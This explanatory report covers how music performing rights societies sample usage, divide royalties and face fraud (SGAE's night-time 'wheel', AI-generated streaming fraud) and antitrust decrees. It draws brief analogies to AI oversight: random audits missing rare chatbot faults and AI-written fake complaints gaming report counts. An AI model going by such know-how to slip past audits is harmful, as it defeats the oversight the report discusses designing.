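PRS for Music sets a minimum number of days to sample from each station, based on how much revenue the station brings in, and picks the days at random within each quarter. The minimum is 181 days for a television channel that brings in £150,000 and 16 for a radio station with the same revenue, perhaps because radio stations repeat the same songs more often. PRS considers sampling effective where the music is highly repetitive. It lists no minimum for radio stations between £500,000 and £750,000. Many stations now exceed the minimums because recognition software supplies almost complete logs of everything except adverts.

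A small sample measures hits well and rare songs badly. If PRS processes four days of a station's year, each play in the sample stands for about 91 plays (365 ÷ 4). The chance of missing a song that the station plays on *k* different days is roughly (1 − 4/365)^*k*.

| Song | Actual plays in the year | Chance that the sample misses it | Estimated plays if the sample catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
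| Played five times every day | 1,825 | 0% | 1,825 |
| Played once on each of ten days | 10 | 90% | Usually 91 |
| Played once | 1 | 99% | 91 |

The method is fair on average, since a 1-in-91 chance of credit for 91 plays averages out to credit for one play. A publisher with 10,000 rarely played songs would get roughly the right total. But if each play is worth 50p, a songwriter with a single play almost always gets nothing and very occasionally gets about £46. Raising the sample to 32 days would still leave a 40% chance of missing the song played on ten days. Audits of AI models have the same weakness. Someone who reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in every 100,000.

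The Television Music License Committee (TVMLC) negotiates with the societies on behalf of local American television stations. Its *Music Use Survey* estimates how much music the stations broadcast and what share of it each society controls. TVMLC randomly selects about 200 stations and two weeks for each, then samples four days in each week (Saturday, Sunday and two weekdays), or about 1,600 station-days in total. The survey excludes programmes whose music the big networks license separately.

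The committee combines cue sheets with audience figures and counts one minute of music heard by one viewer as one unit. Where a cue sheet is missing, the committee substitutes another episode of the programme, local news from the same station, or programmes of the same genre. The sample can be fairly small because the committee wants the shares of only four organisations (ASCAP, BMI, SESAC and GMR). All four have big catalogues, so their music should turn up often, but the same 1,600 station-days would be a poor basis for paying someone who wrote one jingle for one station.

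### Live music in small venues

Fingerprinting is little help in identifying what a covers band plays in a hotel bar, so PRS pays the market research company Ipsos to send people to listen. Its researchers make around 1,000 visits a year to unticketed live events, mostly in pubs, clubs and hotels, concentrating on those likely to feature covers. They note every song. Unlike the investigators who gather evidence for lawsuits, they collect this information only to help divide money that venues have already paid. PRS divides it according to the number of times each song appears in the survey.

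A thousand visits should pick up the standards that bands play all over the country, but would miss most singers who perform their own songs in two or three local pubs. PRS recognised this in 2010 and decided to use the survey mainly for covers and rely on members to report performances of original material.

Under the PRS gigs and clubs scheme, a member submits a set list through the website within a year of the performance. PRS pays a flat rate for the gig and divides it among the songs by length. It checks that the venue had a licence and spot-checks whether gigs took place. It rejects claims for events that the survey or a concert licence already accounts for. The money comes out of the same pool that pays for covers, so a false claim takes money from other songwriters.

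Songwriters who perform their own work know what they played and have a reason to report it. A songwriter doesn't know when a stranger performs one of their songs in another town, and so depends on the survey. Reports from people affected by AI would likewise miss harms they don't know about.

### Dance venues

For DJs, PRS combines all three methods. The company DJ Monitor has installed devices in some venues to record the sound and send it away for identification. PRS divides those venues' fees according to the music identified. If a chain has devices in only some of its clubs, PRS uses the data from those clubs for the rest. PRS sets aside 3.2% of DJ revenue for music played in specialist dance clubs and divides it using data from devices in a selection of them.

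For the remaining venues, Ipsos researchers make visits and count the songs played. PRS uses these counts directly only for songs that appear at least three times. Suppose the survey records 10,000 performances, and 4,000 of them are of such songs. Those songs get 40% of the money, in proportion to their counts. PRS distributes the other 60% to different songs, using a mixture of radio playlists and data from the devices in chain clubs. This keeps one or two chance plays from deciding who gets paid.

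### Radio playlists as a stand-in for pubs

Background music in pubs is the clearest case of analogy. So many pubs play so many different songs that PRS considers even a representative sample too expensive. Ipsos researchers visit some pubs and write down the songs, and PRS compares their lists with broadcasters' logs to find the combination of stations that best matches them. It then divides the money from pubs according to what those stations played, rather than the lists themselves.

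Suppose the closest match is 60% Station A and 40% Station B. If a song accounts for 3% of the plays on Station A and 0.5% on Station B, it gets 2% of the money (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.5%). A folk song that the researchers heard in several pubs gets nothing from this pool if neither station played it, while a song from Station A gets paid even if no pub played it. Many less popular songwriters object to this use of proxy data.

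The approach still makes statistical sense. A small survey can't reliably count the plays of each of thousands of songs, but it can show that pubs sound more like one station than another, because every song it records is evidence about the overall mix. PRS already has the pubs' money, so it needs only a reasonable way to divide it. An analogy would be much less useful to someone trying to prove that a particular AI system had harmed a particular person.

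PRS has better information about some of the equipment in pubs. If a radio is on, the station's log shows what customers heard, and PRS uses audience research to estimate which stations are on in public places. For jukeboxes, it gets records of actual plays from Soundnet, a supplier that had almost 80% of the market in 2016. Some companies that provide background music to chains also send logs of what their systems played. If a supplier sends only a list of available songs, PRS divides half of the relevant money according to that list and puts the other half into a general pool.

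PRS makes exceptions where ordinary radio would be a poor guide. Researchers survey South Asian restaurants separately, and the money goes to the songs the researchers hear. For fitness classes, PRS uses data on the music that a supplier provides to gyms, and for shops at Christmas it uses data from the six weeks before New Year's Day. Welsh-language songs get a fixed annual sum, which PRS divides using Welsh-language broadcasts. Each exception requires somebody to notice that the usual data leave a group out, which is harder when the group is small or has no voice in the society.

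Analogy's share of public performance revenue rose from 53% in October 2022 (PRS for Music, 2022) to 61% in 2026, despite improvements in recognition software. Over the same period, sampling's share fell from 18% to 9% and the census share rose from 29% to 30%. These are shares of money, so they could have changed because some kinds of venue started paying more and others less, even if PRS's methods stayed the same.

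## Misallocated money, fraud and capture inside the societies

When PRS divides money from pubs according to radio playlists, the choice of playlists determines which songwriters get paid. People who stand to gain can try to influence that choice or the data behind it. This resembles the economist Charles Goodhart's observation in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. Money can also go to the wrong people without anybody cheating.

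### Small venues, big songwriters

In September 2024 members of Congress asked how accurately American societies pay lesser-known songwriters. The US Copyright Office (2025) responded with a summary of more than 5,000 comments, over 4,600 of them nearly identical letters from ASCAP members. The views below are those of the commenters, not the Office's findings.

The National Independent Venue Association, whose members pay the societies' fees, said that performers in small venues wrote 94% of the songs they played. It argued that proxy data favour commercially successful songwriters, so small venues' fees go to people who have nothing to do with their shows. The 94% comes from an unpublished study, and the association has an interest in showing that its members get poor value. Still, the direction of the bias is hard to dispute, because songs performed only in local bars don't appear on radio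 playlists.

Radio data undercount local songs every time, so collecting more radio data would not reduce the bias the way a larger random sample reduces sampling error.

Suppose a bar pays a society $1,000 a year, and its bands play 94 of their own songs for every six hits. The bands' songs would earn $940 if the society paid according to use, but they earn nothing if it pays according to radio playlists. Not all of the $940 would go to the bands, however. Sound Music Cities, which gathers data on local music scenes, estimates that 45–60% of local music creators belong to no society. If half of the bands' songs are by non-members, the society is diverting about $470 from its members. The bar could complain about paying the other $470, since it didn't need the society's permission to have those songs performed.

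None of the societies that answered the question thought their methods put lesser-known songwriters at a disadvantage. ASCAP called its distribution policy "objective and agnostic". It said it asks managers, promoters and venues for set lists, but they usually don't provide them. BMI said the "vast majority" of venues and promoters take no responsibility for reporting what bands play. Their licences generally don't require it, and BMI presented this as a benefit to small businesses, which pay a flat fee and have no paperwork. It also argued that tracking every live performance would cost more than the extra royalties were worth. The publishers' trade association added that songwriters and publishers would bear that cost.

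The societies therefore concentrate on big events. According to the National Independent Talent Organization, ASCAP directly tracks only the top 2,500 shows and BMI only the top 300 tours. Other performers can submit their own set lists, and the independent songwriter Richard Paul told the US Copyright Office that this had worked. But Paul complained that ASCAP does not forward the lists to BMI, which represents some of Paul's co-writers. The talent organisation said it had heard many times that reporting was too cumbersome for the money involved.

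ASCAP tells unhappy songwriters that they can join another society. That would put pressure on the societies if songwriters could tell how much they were losing, but one commenter doubted that lesser-known writers can know whether they have been paid properly. If the commenter is right, underpayment by a society is also a dispersed harm, and songwriters have nobody to monitor it. According to CMU's *Does the US really need so many performing rights organisations* (2025), how to divide money without full usage data is controversial everywhere, and many societies have faced criticism for not explaining their policies.

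### Night-time television in Spain

The Spanish society SGAE had rules for dividing television royalties that were well worth gaming. Channels paid it a fee for the whole catalogue, and the rules gave far too much of that money to music that hardly anyone heard. According to El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE*, 70% of the royalties for music on television went to pieces broadcast at night, when the channels had 1% of their audience. Relative to its audience, night-time music earned about 230 times as much as the rest (70 ÷ 1, compared with 30 ÷ 99). PRS, by contrast, gives a minute of radio music less weight late at night than in the morning.

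The scheme based on this rule became known as "la rueda", the wheel. Investigators suspected that between 2006 and 2011 some SGAE members made minimal changes to other people's music and claimed the royalties when channels broadcast the results overnight. Antón Reixa, who lost the presidency of SGAE in July 2013 and blamed this dispute for it, wrote to members that eleven authors might have collected more than €25 million in five years. That would be about €450,000 a year each.

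Some channels had a reason to take part because they owned music publishers, which received a share of the royalties for the pieces they published. Such a channel could get part of its licence fee back by playing its own publisher's music overnight. Plural, a professional association, said that the channels controlled up to half of the money from night-time music in this way. If that is right, and night-time music earned 70% of the total, up to 35% of the royalties for television music went to publishers that the channels owned.

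In June 2017 police searched SGAE's headquarters and several regional television stations and arrested 18 people. SGAE replied that the case concerned some of its more than 120,000 members and a former employee, not the society itself. It said its board had been fighting the practice for years and had approved a reform in February 2015. *Spain* (Del Valle, 2020) reports that by February 2020 a national court was investigating the role of 14 channels, including the public broadcaster RTVE, in a possible fraud of €100 million.

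Pressure also came from abroad. Foreign societies rely on SGAE to pay their members for music played in Spain, so they had money at stake and were harder to ignore than an individual songwriter. CISAC, the international confederation, gave SGAE 17 recommendations in April 2018 and began a sanction procedure that December. On 30 May 2019 its member societies voted by a 90% majority to expel SGAE for a year. CISAC (2019) cited discriminatory treatment of rightsholders and unfair distribution of royalties. Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish collection society SGAE, plagued by corruption claims, kicked out* links the unfair distribution to the wheel, although CISAC's statements do not name the scheme. CISAC extended the expulsion in May 2020, according to Legrand (2020).

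CISAC readmitted SGAE on 10 March 2021, about 15 years after the alleged fraud began. CISAC (2021) listed SGAE's reforms, which included a 20% cap on royalties for night-time music and a project to correct for inaudible music in usage reports. Broadcasters had evidently been reporting, and SGAE counting, music that no viewer could hear. The cap was a large but crude improvement. If night-time music received the full 20% and still had 1% of the audience, it would earn about 25 times as much as other music relative to its audience.

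SGAE survived the scandal and paid €360 million to 97,415 members in 2025, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*.

### Who decides how to divide the money

SGAE's members could have fixed the rules themselves much earlier, but according to CISAC, previous attempts at reform had failed "when the decisive moment arrived". The way societies allocate votes may be part of the reason.

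In a traditional society, members elect a board, and the board or a general meeting decides how to distribute royalties. ASCAP's board, made up of songwriters and publishers, sets its distribution rules. Other American societies belong to investors. The private equity firm New Mountain Capital, for example, bought BMI in 2024. BMI's songwriters can leave but cannot vote on how it is run.

Many member-run societies give more votes to members who earn more. Suppose a society has 10,000 members, of whom 9,900 earn €200 a year in royalties and 100 earn €50,000. The 100 high earners would have 1% of the votes if every member had one vote, and 72% if votes were proportional to royalties.

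When a society weights votes by royalties, the members who earn the most under its distribution rules also have the most say over those rules. SGAE weighted votes this way, so members who earned a lot from night-time television also gained votes they could use to defend that income.

There is still a good argument for weighting votes. Joining a society is usually cheap, so if all votes were equal, thousands of members whose songs are hardly ever played could vote themselves the money that a few hundred popular songs bring in. Large publishers might then take their catalogues elsewhere, which would make the blanket licence worth less to venues. In the Spanish case, publishers were among those who complained to CISAC of discrimination, and one condition of SGAE's return was that it restore the representation of all its rightsholders on its governing bodies, so the dispute was not simply about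 big members exploiting small ones.

EU Directive 2014/26 kept weighted voting but limited it. A society must hold a general meeting of members at least once a year, and that meeting appoints and dismisses the directors and approves the general distribution policy. Every member has the right to take part and vote. Governments may allow restrictions on this right based on how long someone has been a member or how much they earn, but only if the restrictions are fair and proportionate. Members can appoint someone else to vote for them. A supervisory body that fairly represents the different categories of members must monitor the managers, who must declare their conflicts of interest every year.

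The directive also requires societies to pay members, normally within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the fees. They must tell each member what they paid for each type of use and what they deducted. They must publish their distribution policy and an annual transparency report with audited accounts. They must also have a complaints procedure, and each country must have an authority that can impose penalties.

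These rules would have made the Spanish scheme easier to challenge, but they came late. Countries had until April 2016 to put the directive into national law, and Spain missed that deadline by two years. The rules also leave a gap that matters for any monitoring body. A songwriter whose statement shows €12 from television cannot tell from it whether the correct figure was €120. Checking would require the data behind the payment and somebody able to analyse them. Some commenters in the American inquiry therefore proposed giving songwriters the right to audit their society, as artists often can with a record label.

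### Royalties with no known owner

A digital media trade association told the US Copyright Office that streaming services' reports to societies cover billions of performances a year and identify each recording, but often contain no information about who wrote or published the song. The society has to link the recording to the song and the song to its owners. If five writers share a song equally and one never registered their share, the society doesn't know who to pay that fifth of the royalties.

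The best-known case involves mechanical royalties, which pay for copying a song rather than performing it (streaming requires both rights). The Music Modernization Act of 2018 provided for a single American body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), to license these rights to streaming services and pay the owners. The Act also offered services some protection from lawsuits over past use if they handed over the royalties they could not match to their owners. In February 2021 the MLC announced that 20 services had transferred about $424 million. Apple Music and Spotify accounted for roughly three-quarters of it.

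The Act directs the MLC to divide money that remains unclaimed among known copyright owners according to their market share. If the MLC did not find the owners of any of the $424 million, a publisher with a quarter of the market would get about $106 million for songs that were probably not its own. Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board, so most of the people in charge of the search for owners represent companies that would gain if it failed.

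Congress anticipated this conflict. A committee with equal numbers of songwriters and publishers oversees the policy on unclaimed royalties, and the MLC has to publish information about unmatched works so that owners can come forward. Publishers must also pass on to songwriters at least half of the unclaimed money they receive for those writers' songs. These safeguards make it harder to neglect the search, but they don't remove the incentive to neglect it. A simpler protection would be to spend unclaimed money on something that doesn't benefit those who control the search. The EU directive allows governments to require this, for example by reserving the money for social, cultural or educational activities that benefit rightholders.

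A body that won compensation for people harmed by an AI system would face the same question if it could not trace them all. If it kept the leftover money, it would gain by tracing fewer people.

### Invented listeners

Streaming services share part of their revenue among rightsholders, and songs with more streams get a larger share. From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, from North Carolina, uploaded songs to the services, including AI-generated ones, and used automated accounts to play them. He used up to 10,000 accounts at a time (Compton, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, 2026). In one month of 2023 they produced 80.9 million streams (WSOC TV, *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*, 2026). With 10,000 accounts, that is about one song every five minutes on each account, day and night.

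Services would have noticed if one unknown song had suddenly received 80 million plays. Prosecutors said Smith therefore used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks (The Washington Times, 2026). Spread over 200,000 tracks, 80.9 million streams a month come to about 13 plays per track per day, which looks like normal listening for an obscure song with a few fans. Before AI, a fraudster could rent bots but would have struggled to obtain that much music.

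Fake streams take money from real musicians. Suppose a service has $1 million to share among 200 million genuine streams. If a fraudster adds 10 million fake ones, the fraudster collects about $47,600, and an artist who would have earned $100 gets about $95. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this. Smith made about $8 million, and if a million artists had shared the loss equally, each would have lost $8 over seven years, too little for any of them to detect, let alone sue over.

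Organisations that could see the overall pattern were better placed to detect the fraud. Streaming services noticed possible fraud and questioned Smith, who lied to them. The MLC withheld mechanical royalties and challenged Smith in 2023, but by then the scheme had been running for about six years.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to give up the $8 million. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought closer to four years. Cooke describes it as the first American conviction for streaming fraud, though Danish authorities had brought an earlier case. The prison term matters because giving back the money only returns a fraudster to the starting point. Statutory damages against unlicensed venues matter for the same reason.

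The day after the sentence, the US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into streaming fraud at the request of a member of Congress. The Office is asking how common the practice is, how well existing countermeasures work and whether the law should change. Its *Music Streaming Fraud* describes methods that include using bots, hijacking other people's accounts and running "click farms". First comments were due by 23 November 2026, and replies are due by 21 December.

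A society can also pad its catalogue with little effort. In the Office's earlier inquiry, BMI said that a newer society, Pro Music Rights, claimed 7.4% of the American market solely because it had an estimated 2 million works. That is more than SESAC and GMR have combined. BMI said it was unclear whether some of the entries were real music, and that the catalogue reportedly included AI-generated works. Pro Music Rights did not submit a reply to these criticisms. Whether or not they are right, software can now write a song in seconds, so the number of works in a catalogue is a poor measure of a society's importance.

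If AI developers were investigated based on the number of reports against them, a competitor could use software to quickly write thousands of plausible complaints, each different enough to pass as a separate user's experience. A developer could also reduce the number of reports against it by making its complaint form hard to find. Paying people for each report would attract fabricated ones, even from those with no interest in the outcome. A monitoring body would have to check at least a random sample of reports against evidence that the sender can't easily invent, such as the developer's logs.

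## Antitrust limits on bodies that license for everyone

A society that counts every song correctly and pays its members fairly can still charge venues too much. Two songwriters whose songs would suit the same bar are competitors, so if one asks $50, the other can ask $40. Once both join a society, it sets one fee for both, and neither undercuts the other. Antitrust law normally treats price agreements between competitors as one of the worst offences.

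Competition between songwriters does little for a bar that can't afford to deal with them separately. If a bar plays songs by 500 owners and each deal takes $20 worth of time, it would spend $10,000 on negotiations to buy perhaps $500 worth of rights. A performing rights society could charge $1,500, three times the competitive price, and the bar would still save $9,000. Pooling the rights creates this saving, but it also lets the society raise its fee until the saving is nearly gone.

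### The radio boycott and the first decrees

In 1941 ASCAP's catalogue accounted for about 98% of music performances in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion*, filed in 2000. Broadcasters depended on that catalogue, but they were few enough to organise, and in 1939 they founded BMI as a rival supplier. When ASCAP's radio contracts ran out at the end of 1940, it demanded much higher fees, so the networks dropped its songs and played BMI's songs and out-of-copyright tunes instead. They held out until late October 1941, when ASCAP settled for less than it had asked.

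A hotel could not have founded its own society. It would also have struggled to avoid ASCAP's songs, because venues with live music often can't predict or control what the band will play.

In February 1941, during the boycott, the government brought criminal charges and a civil suit against ASCAP. It alleged that members had agreed to license only through ASCAP, that ASCAP sold only blanket licences and refused licences to users who protested about the fees, and that large publishers controlled the society and favoured themselves when it divided the money. ASCAP settled the civil suit within a week by accepting a consent decree, a court order, agreed with the government, that governs later conduct. ASCAP, its president and its entire board then pleaded no contest to the criminal charges, and the court convicted them all. BMI accepted a decree the same year.

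ASCAP's 1941 decree banned exclusive rights and required ASCAP to treat similar users alike, but provided no way to settle disputes over the size of the fee. Two further cases led to a stronger decree. In one, the government sued in 1947 over ASCAP's exclusive agreements with foreign societies, which shut BMI out of partnerships it needed to compete.

A group of about 164 cinemas brought the other case, *Alden-Rochelle v. ASCAP*. Film producers already bought the right to record a song on a soundtrack directly from its publisher. They could have bought the performing right at the same time, but ASCAP barred its members from selling it to them, so every cinema had to pay ASCAP for it. In 1948 the judge ruled that ASCAP was an illegal monopoly but awarded no damages. The cinemas had not proved that ASCAP's fees were unreasonable, but its power to raise prices was enough to break the law. Timberg,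 who represented the government when it negotiated the next decree, describes the case in *The Antitrust Aspects of Merchandising Modern Music*. Publishers that film producers owned or had close ties with received 37% of the publishers' share of ASCAP's revenue, so some of the cinemas' money went back to the film industry.

The amended decree of 1950 stopped ASCAP from licensing cinemas for the music in films. It also created the rate court, a procedure in which a federal judge sets the fee when ASCAP and a user can't agree.

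### Why the Supreme Court spared the blanket licence

CBS had been a leader of the broadcasters who founded BMI, but it sold its stake in 1959 and later sued both societies, arguing that the blanket licence was price fixing. American courts treat some agreements, including most price fixing, as unlawful whatever their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An appeal court put the blanket licence in the first group. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, with one justice dissenting.

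The Court accepted that the songwriters had literally "fixed" a price, but noted that two business partners do the same when they decide what to charge. It asked whether the practice would almost always restrict competition and reduce output, and gave reasons to doubt it. Performing rights would be worth little without enforcement, and ASCAP set its fee as part of a combined service of selling, monitoring and enforcement. The licence also gave buyers immediate use of millions of songs and protection against lawsuits over any of them, which no songwriter could offer alone. Members remained free to sell their rights directly, so CBS had "a real choice".

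The Court left open whether the blanket licence was lawful in network television. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the effects there, and noted that a network might need such a licence much less than a bar does. CBS had never tried to buy rights directly from ASCAP's members. In 1980 the appeal court found that CBS had failed to prove that the licence restrained competition, as ASCAP (2019) recounted in comments to the government.

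In a footnote to its 1979 opinion, the Court wrote that if ASCAP stopped issuing licences and only policed the market and sued infringers, its members could hardly be breaking antitrust law by having no common agent to sell licences. The remark was an aside about copyright owners, but its logic extends to a body that investigates AI harms and sues on behalf of victims, because such a body sets no prices. Its position would be closer to ASCAP's if it sold companies a general release from claims. Rival AI developers that share information with each other face separate antitrust questions.

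### What the decrees require

A new decree replaced ASCAP's old one in 2001. These are the main terms, most of which have counterparts in BMI's decree:

| Term | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Members keep the right to license their songs directly | The society becoming the only seller |
| ASCAP must license anyone who asks | Refusing a licence to a user who objects to the fee |
| Similar users get similar terms | Favouring one radio station over its competitor |
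| A court sets the fee if the two sides can't agree | Charging whatever users will pay to avoid a lawsuit |
| Broadcasters can choose to pay only for programmes that contain ASCAP music | Making users pay the same however little they use |
| ASCAP must list its songs publicly and can't sue over songs missing from the list | Demanding money for a catalogue nobody can check |

The right to buy directly is worth little to a station with a blanket licence, because the station pays ASCAP the same fee even if it buys some songs elsewhere. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice, eight of a station's ten programmes contain ASCAP music. A blanket licence costs $80,000, and a per-programme licence costs $10,000 for each of the eight, plus an administrative fee. With the per-programme licence, the station saves $4,000 if it buys the music for one programme directly for $6,000.

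ASCAP had to offer broadcasters this choice long before 2001, but it set high prices for the per-programme licence and demanded burdensome reports. A judge wrote in 1994 that ASCAP wanted to keep that licence "technically available but practically illusory". The 2001 decree therefore requires a typical user to pay about the same for the same music under either licence, apart from administrative costs.

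The rate court has worked better for large users than for small ones. If ASCAP and a user don't agree on a fee within 60 days, either can ask the court to decide, and ASCAP has to prove that its fee is reasonable. The user can play the music in the meantime and pays an interim fee. But some cases over five years of fees have lasted ten years or more. The 2001 decree was meant to shorten cases by requiring them to be ready for trial within a year, but a bar that is overcharged $100 a year still has no reason to go to court. An overcharge spread over thousands of bars is also a dispersed harm, and venues need a collective body of their own to fight it. Radio stations have the Radio Music License Committee, which negotiates with the societies and goes to court for most commercial stations. When the court sets a fee, ASCAP must offer it to similar users who ask for it.

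Regulators had much less success in protecting ASCAP's smaller members from its larger ones. From 1960, a court order required ASCAP to submit certain changes to how it divided revenue for official review. ASCAP made more than 30 changes over the next four decades, and the Justice Department almost never objected, because it could find no principled way to tell whether a change was fair. When members complained, ASCAP often cited this review as evidence that its methods were fair. The 2001 decree dropped the requirement and relied instead on unhappy members moving to BMI or SESAC.

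Anyone who regulates a monitoring body could make the same mistake. An official can check whether the body publishes its accounts or answers complaints on time, but it is much harder to decide whether the body gives enough attention to one group of victims compared with another. A regulator that approves such choices without a standard for judging them may only make them harder to challenge.

### ASCAP's exclusive contracts

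From about 2008, ASCAP signed contracts that took away some members' freedom to license their own works, a freedom on which the Supreme Court had partly relied. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause* (2016), about 150 contracts with songwriters and publishers gave ASCAP the exclusive right to license their works. ASCAP's standard membership agreement had no such clause. ASCAP included it in separate deals that offered members with valuable catalogues advances, guaranteed payments or loans to keep them from joining a rival.

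The department asked the court to hold ASCAP in contempt for violating the 2001 decree. By late 2015 about 100 of the contracts had expired, and ASCAP had cancelled the exclusive terms in the rest that September, Courthouse News (2016) reported. ASCAP said it had never enforced those terms, according to MusicRow's *ASCAP Announces Settlement Agreement With U.S. Department of Justice* (2016). That may be true, but a member who has signed away the right to license directly might turn down a radio station's offer even if ASCAP never enforces the contract.

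ASCAP agreed to pay $1.75 million and change its practices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim against ASCAP*. Publishers on its board can no longer take part in approving licences, because they can also license their own catalogues directly and would be helping to set a competitor's terms.

The payment comes to about $11,700 per contract. ASCAP collected more than $1 billion a year, so it took in the whole sum about every 15 hours. By comparison, Roscoe's, the chicken restaurant that played eight songs without a licence, had to pay almost $200,000. The contracts lasted for years even though the decree was in force, which suggests that a rule against exclusivity needs somebody to inspect the contracts regularly.

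### Calls to end the decrees

The U.S. Department of Justice has twice considered loosening the decrees in recent years. It closed one review in August 2016 without changes, according to its *Justice Department Completes Review of ASCAP and BMI Consent Decrees*, and began another in 2019.

ASCAP told the second review that the decree was outdated because courts no longer assume that exclusive contracts or high prices are unlawful, and because many of the companies that buy licences, such as Google, Amazon and Comcast, are far larger than ASCAP. It proposed a temporary decree that would keep direct licensing, licences on request, the rate court and alternatives to the blanket licence for a transition period, after which these protections would end too. The argument is fairly persuasive for a streaming service with its own lawyers, but less so for a small buyer such as a bar, which doesn't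 benefit from Amazon's bargaining power.

Some publishers wanted the right to withdraw their songs from ASCAP's and BMI's streaming licences while leaving them in the licences for bars and radio, because they expected to get more from streaming services by negotiating alone. The courts ruled in 2013 that the decrees did not allow such partial withdrawals. If large publishers could remove the most profitable uses, the societies would be left with the uses that cost most to monitor and bring in least. A body that pools legal claims could have a similar problem if the victims with the largest claims preferred to sue separately.

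The department received more than 800 comments and held a two-day workshop. In January 2021 it closed the review without changing either decree. *Statement of the Department of Justice* (Delrahim, 2021), issued by the head of the department's antitrust division, argued that a working market would set fees better than permanent decrees. But it acknowledged that many people in the industry thought the original dangers remained, and it recommended a review every five years. In *An Open Letter*, the heads of the two societies said they were disappointed (Matthews and O'Neill, 2021).

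### From three societies to six

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI, which together had about 90% of the market in 2021. In 2000 the Justice Department counted one other significant society, SESAC. In its 2025 summary of public comments, the US Copyright Office discussed four others: SESAC, Global Music Rights (GMR), AllTrack and Pro Music Rights. These four don't have to license everyone who asks or accept fees set by the rate court, but they are still subject to ordinary antitrust law. Radio stations sued SESAC under that law, and SESAC settled in 2015 by agreeing to arbitration over its fees.

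Lighter regulation is one reason to start a society, and the Office warned as early as 2015 that the difference in treatment could encourage new ones. Commenters added that tracking music has become cheaper, that a new society needs no official approval, and that songs now have more writers, who can each belong to a different society. A court decided that BMI may license just its members' share of a song, so a radio station needs permission from every co-writer's society, and someone who owns 10% of a song can stop the station from playing it.

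Buyers of music say that new societies have raised prices. In their comments, the Radio Music License Committee and Motion Picture Association said that GMR drew songwriters such as Bruce Springsteen and Bruno Mars away from ASCAP and BMI by promising them more money than a regulated society could get. Stations then had to pay GMR for songs that their licences used to cover, and ASCAP and BMI did not lower their fees to match. ASCAP has since cited SESAC's and GMR's rates in court as evidence that its own should rise.

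More sellers usually mean lower prices, but only if buyers can choose between them. A pop station needs to play chart songs, and these come from every major society. The societies' licences are therefore complements, like a left shoe and a right shoe sold by different shops. The economist Antoine Cournot showed in the 19th century that separate monopolists who sell complements charge more in total than one monopolist who sells them all.

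Suppose 1,200 bars are considering playing music, and each extra dollar on the total price makes one of them decide against it. If every bar needs a licence from every society and each society tries to earn as much as it can, the results are as follows:

| Number of societies | Fee for each licence | Total cost to a bar | Bars that pay | Income of all societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $600 | 600 | $360,000 |
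| 2 | $400 | $800 | 400 | $320,000 |
| 4 | $240 | $960 | 240 | $230,400 |

Each society sets its fee without counting the money the others lose when that fee drives a bar away. As a result, bars pay more, fewer of them have music, and songwriters as a group earn less, even before counting the cost of running four organisations. The rate court reduces this effect by limiting what ASCAP and BMI can charge. The effect also depends on bars needing every licence. A shop can subscribe to a background music service that has already cleared the rights, and BMI told the Copyright Office that some venues could choose their playlists to fit a few licences. ASCAP responded to complaints about rising costs by saying that users now pay the true market value of some of the rights and that catalogues have grown.

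### Catalogues that nobody can check

A licence is useful only if the society selling it controls songs that the buyer might play. Several commenters said they could not tell whether AllTrack did. According to BMI, anyone searching AllTrack's catalogue had to enter two details, such as a title and a songwriter, so a bar owner had to know already which song to look for. AllTrack's website displayed the band No Doubt and the singer Billy Ray Cyrus, but commenters said AllTrack seemed to control only a share of one song performed by each.

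AllTrack replied that its catalogue had always been open to the public, that one detail was enough to search it, and that the company never claimed rights it did not have. It added that thousands of businesses had found its music valuable enough to perform. Even if all of this is true, a bar owner would have to check songs one at a time to find out whether the licence was worth buying.

BMI's complaints about Pro Music Rights were more serious. BMI said that searches of the Pro Music Rights catalogue returned titles such as "goodish mesothelioma", by artists who may not exist. It also cited a court's account of an employee at another company who unknowingly agreed to a licence when he created an account on the Pro Music Rights website to look at the catalogue. Within hours, $4,300 had left his bank account and he had an invoice for more than $9,500. When the Copyright Office mentioned Pro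 Music Rights in its call for comments, the society's parent company announced that it had received official federal recognition. The Office replied in its summary that the mention had no effect on the society's legal status. In its comments, Pro Music Rights promised members and venues real-time figures on use.

If a society asks a bar for $300 a year, the owner may pay without investigating, even if they have never heard of the society, because they fear statutory damages. The threat of these damages helps honest societies enforce small claims, but it is just as useful to a society with almost nothing to license.

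ASCAP cannot sue over songs it has not listed, which deals with the problem well because a society under this rule cannot enforce a catalogue it hides. Some venuesʼ representatives want a similar rule for every society, under which a society could claim statutory damages only if it kept its data up to date in a central database. ASCAP and BMI already run a joint database called Songview, and SESAC and GMR agreed in 2025 to add their songs. But users complain that Songview is incomplete and carries a warning not to rely on it. Others pointed to existing law, including special rules for societies in 27 states. Those laws help bars that are willing to sue, but a bar usually won't sue over a $300 demand.

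### National monopolies in Europe

Most European countries have one main society for songwriters' performing rights, so a café normally needs only one licence for the songs. Governments deal with the resulting monopoly through supervision and competition law. In Britain, for example, a specialised tribunal can settle disputes over PRS's fees.

The arrangement works less well for a company that operates across borders. The broadcaster RTL and the music service Music Choice complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, that they could not get one licence for several countries. In July 2008 the Commission ruled against 24 societies. The ruling is known as the CISAC decision, named after the confederation whose model contract many of them had used. The Commission objected to clauses that stopped songwriters from choosing a foreign society or gave each society exclusive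 rights in its own country. It also found that the societies had coordinated to limit their licences to their home territories. The decision covered internet, satellite and cable use, not music played in cafés, and imposed no fines.

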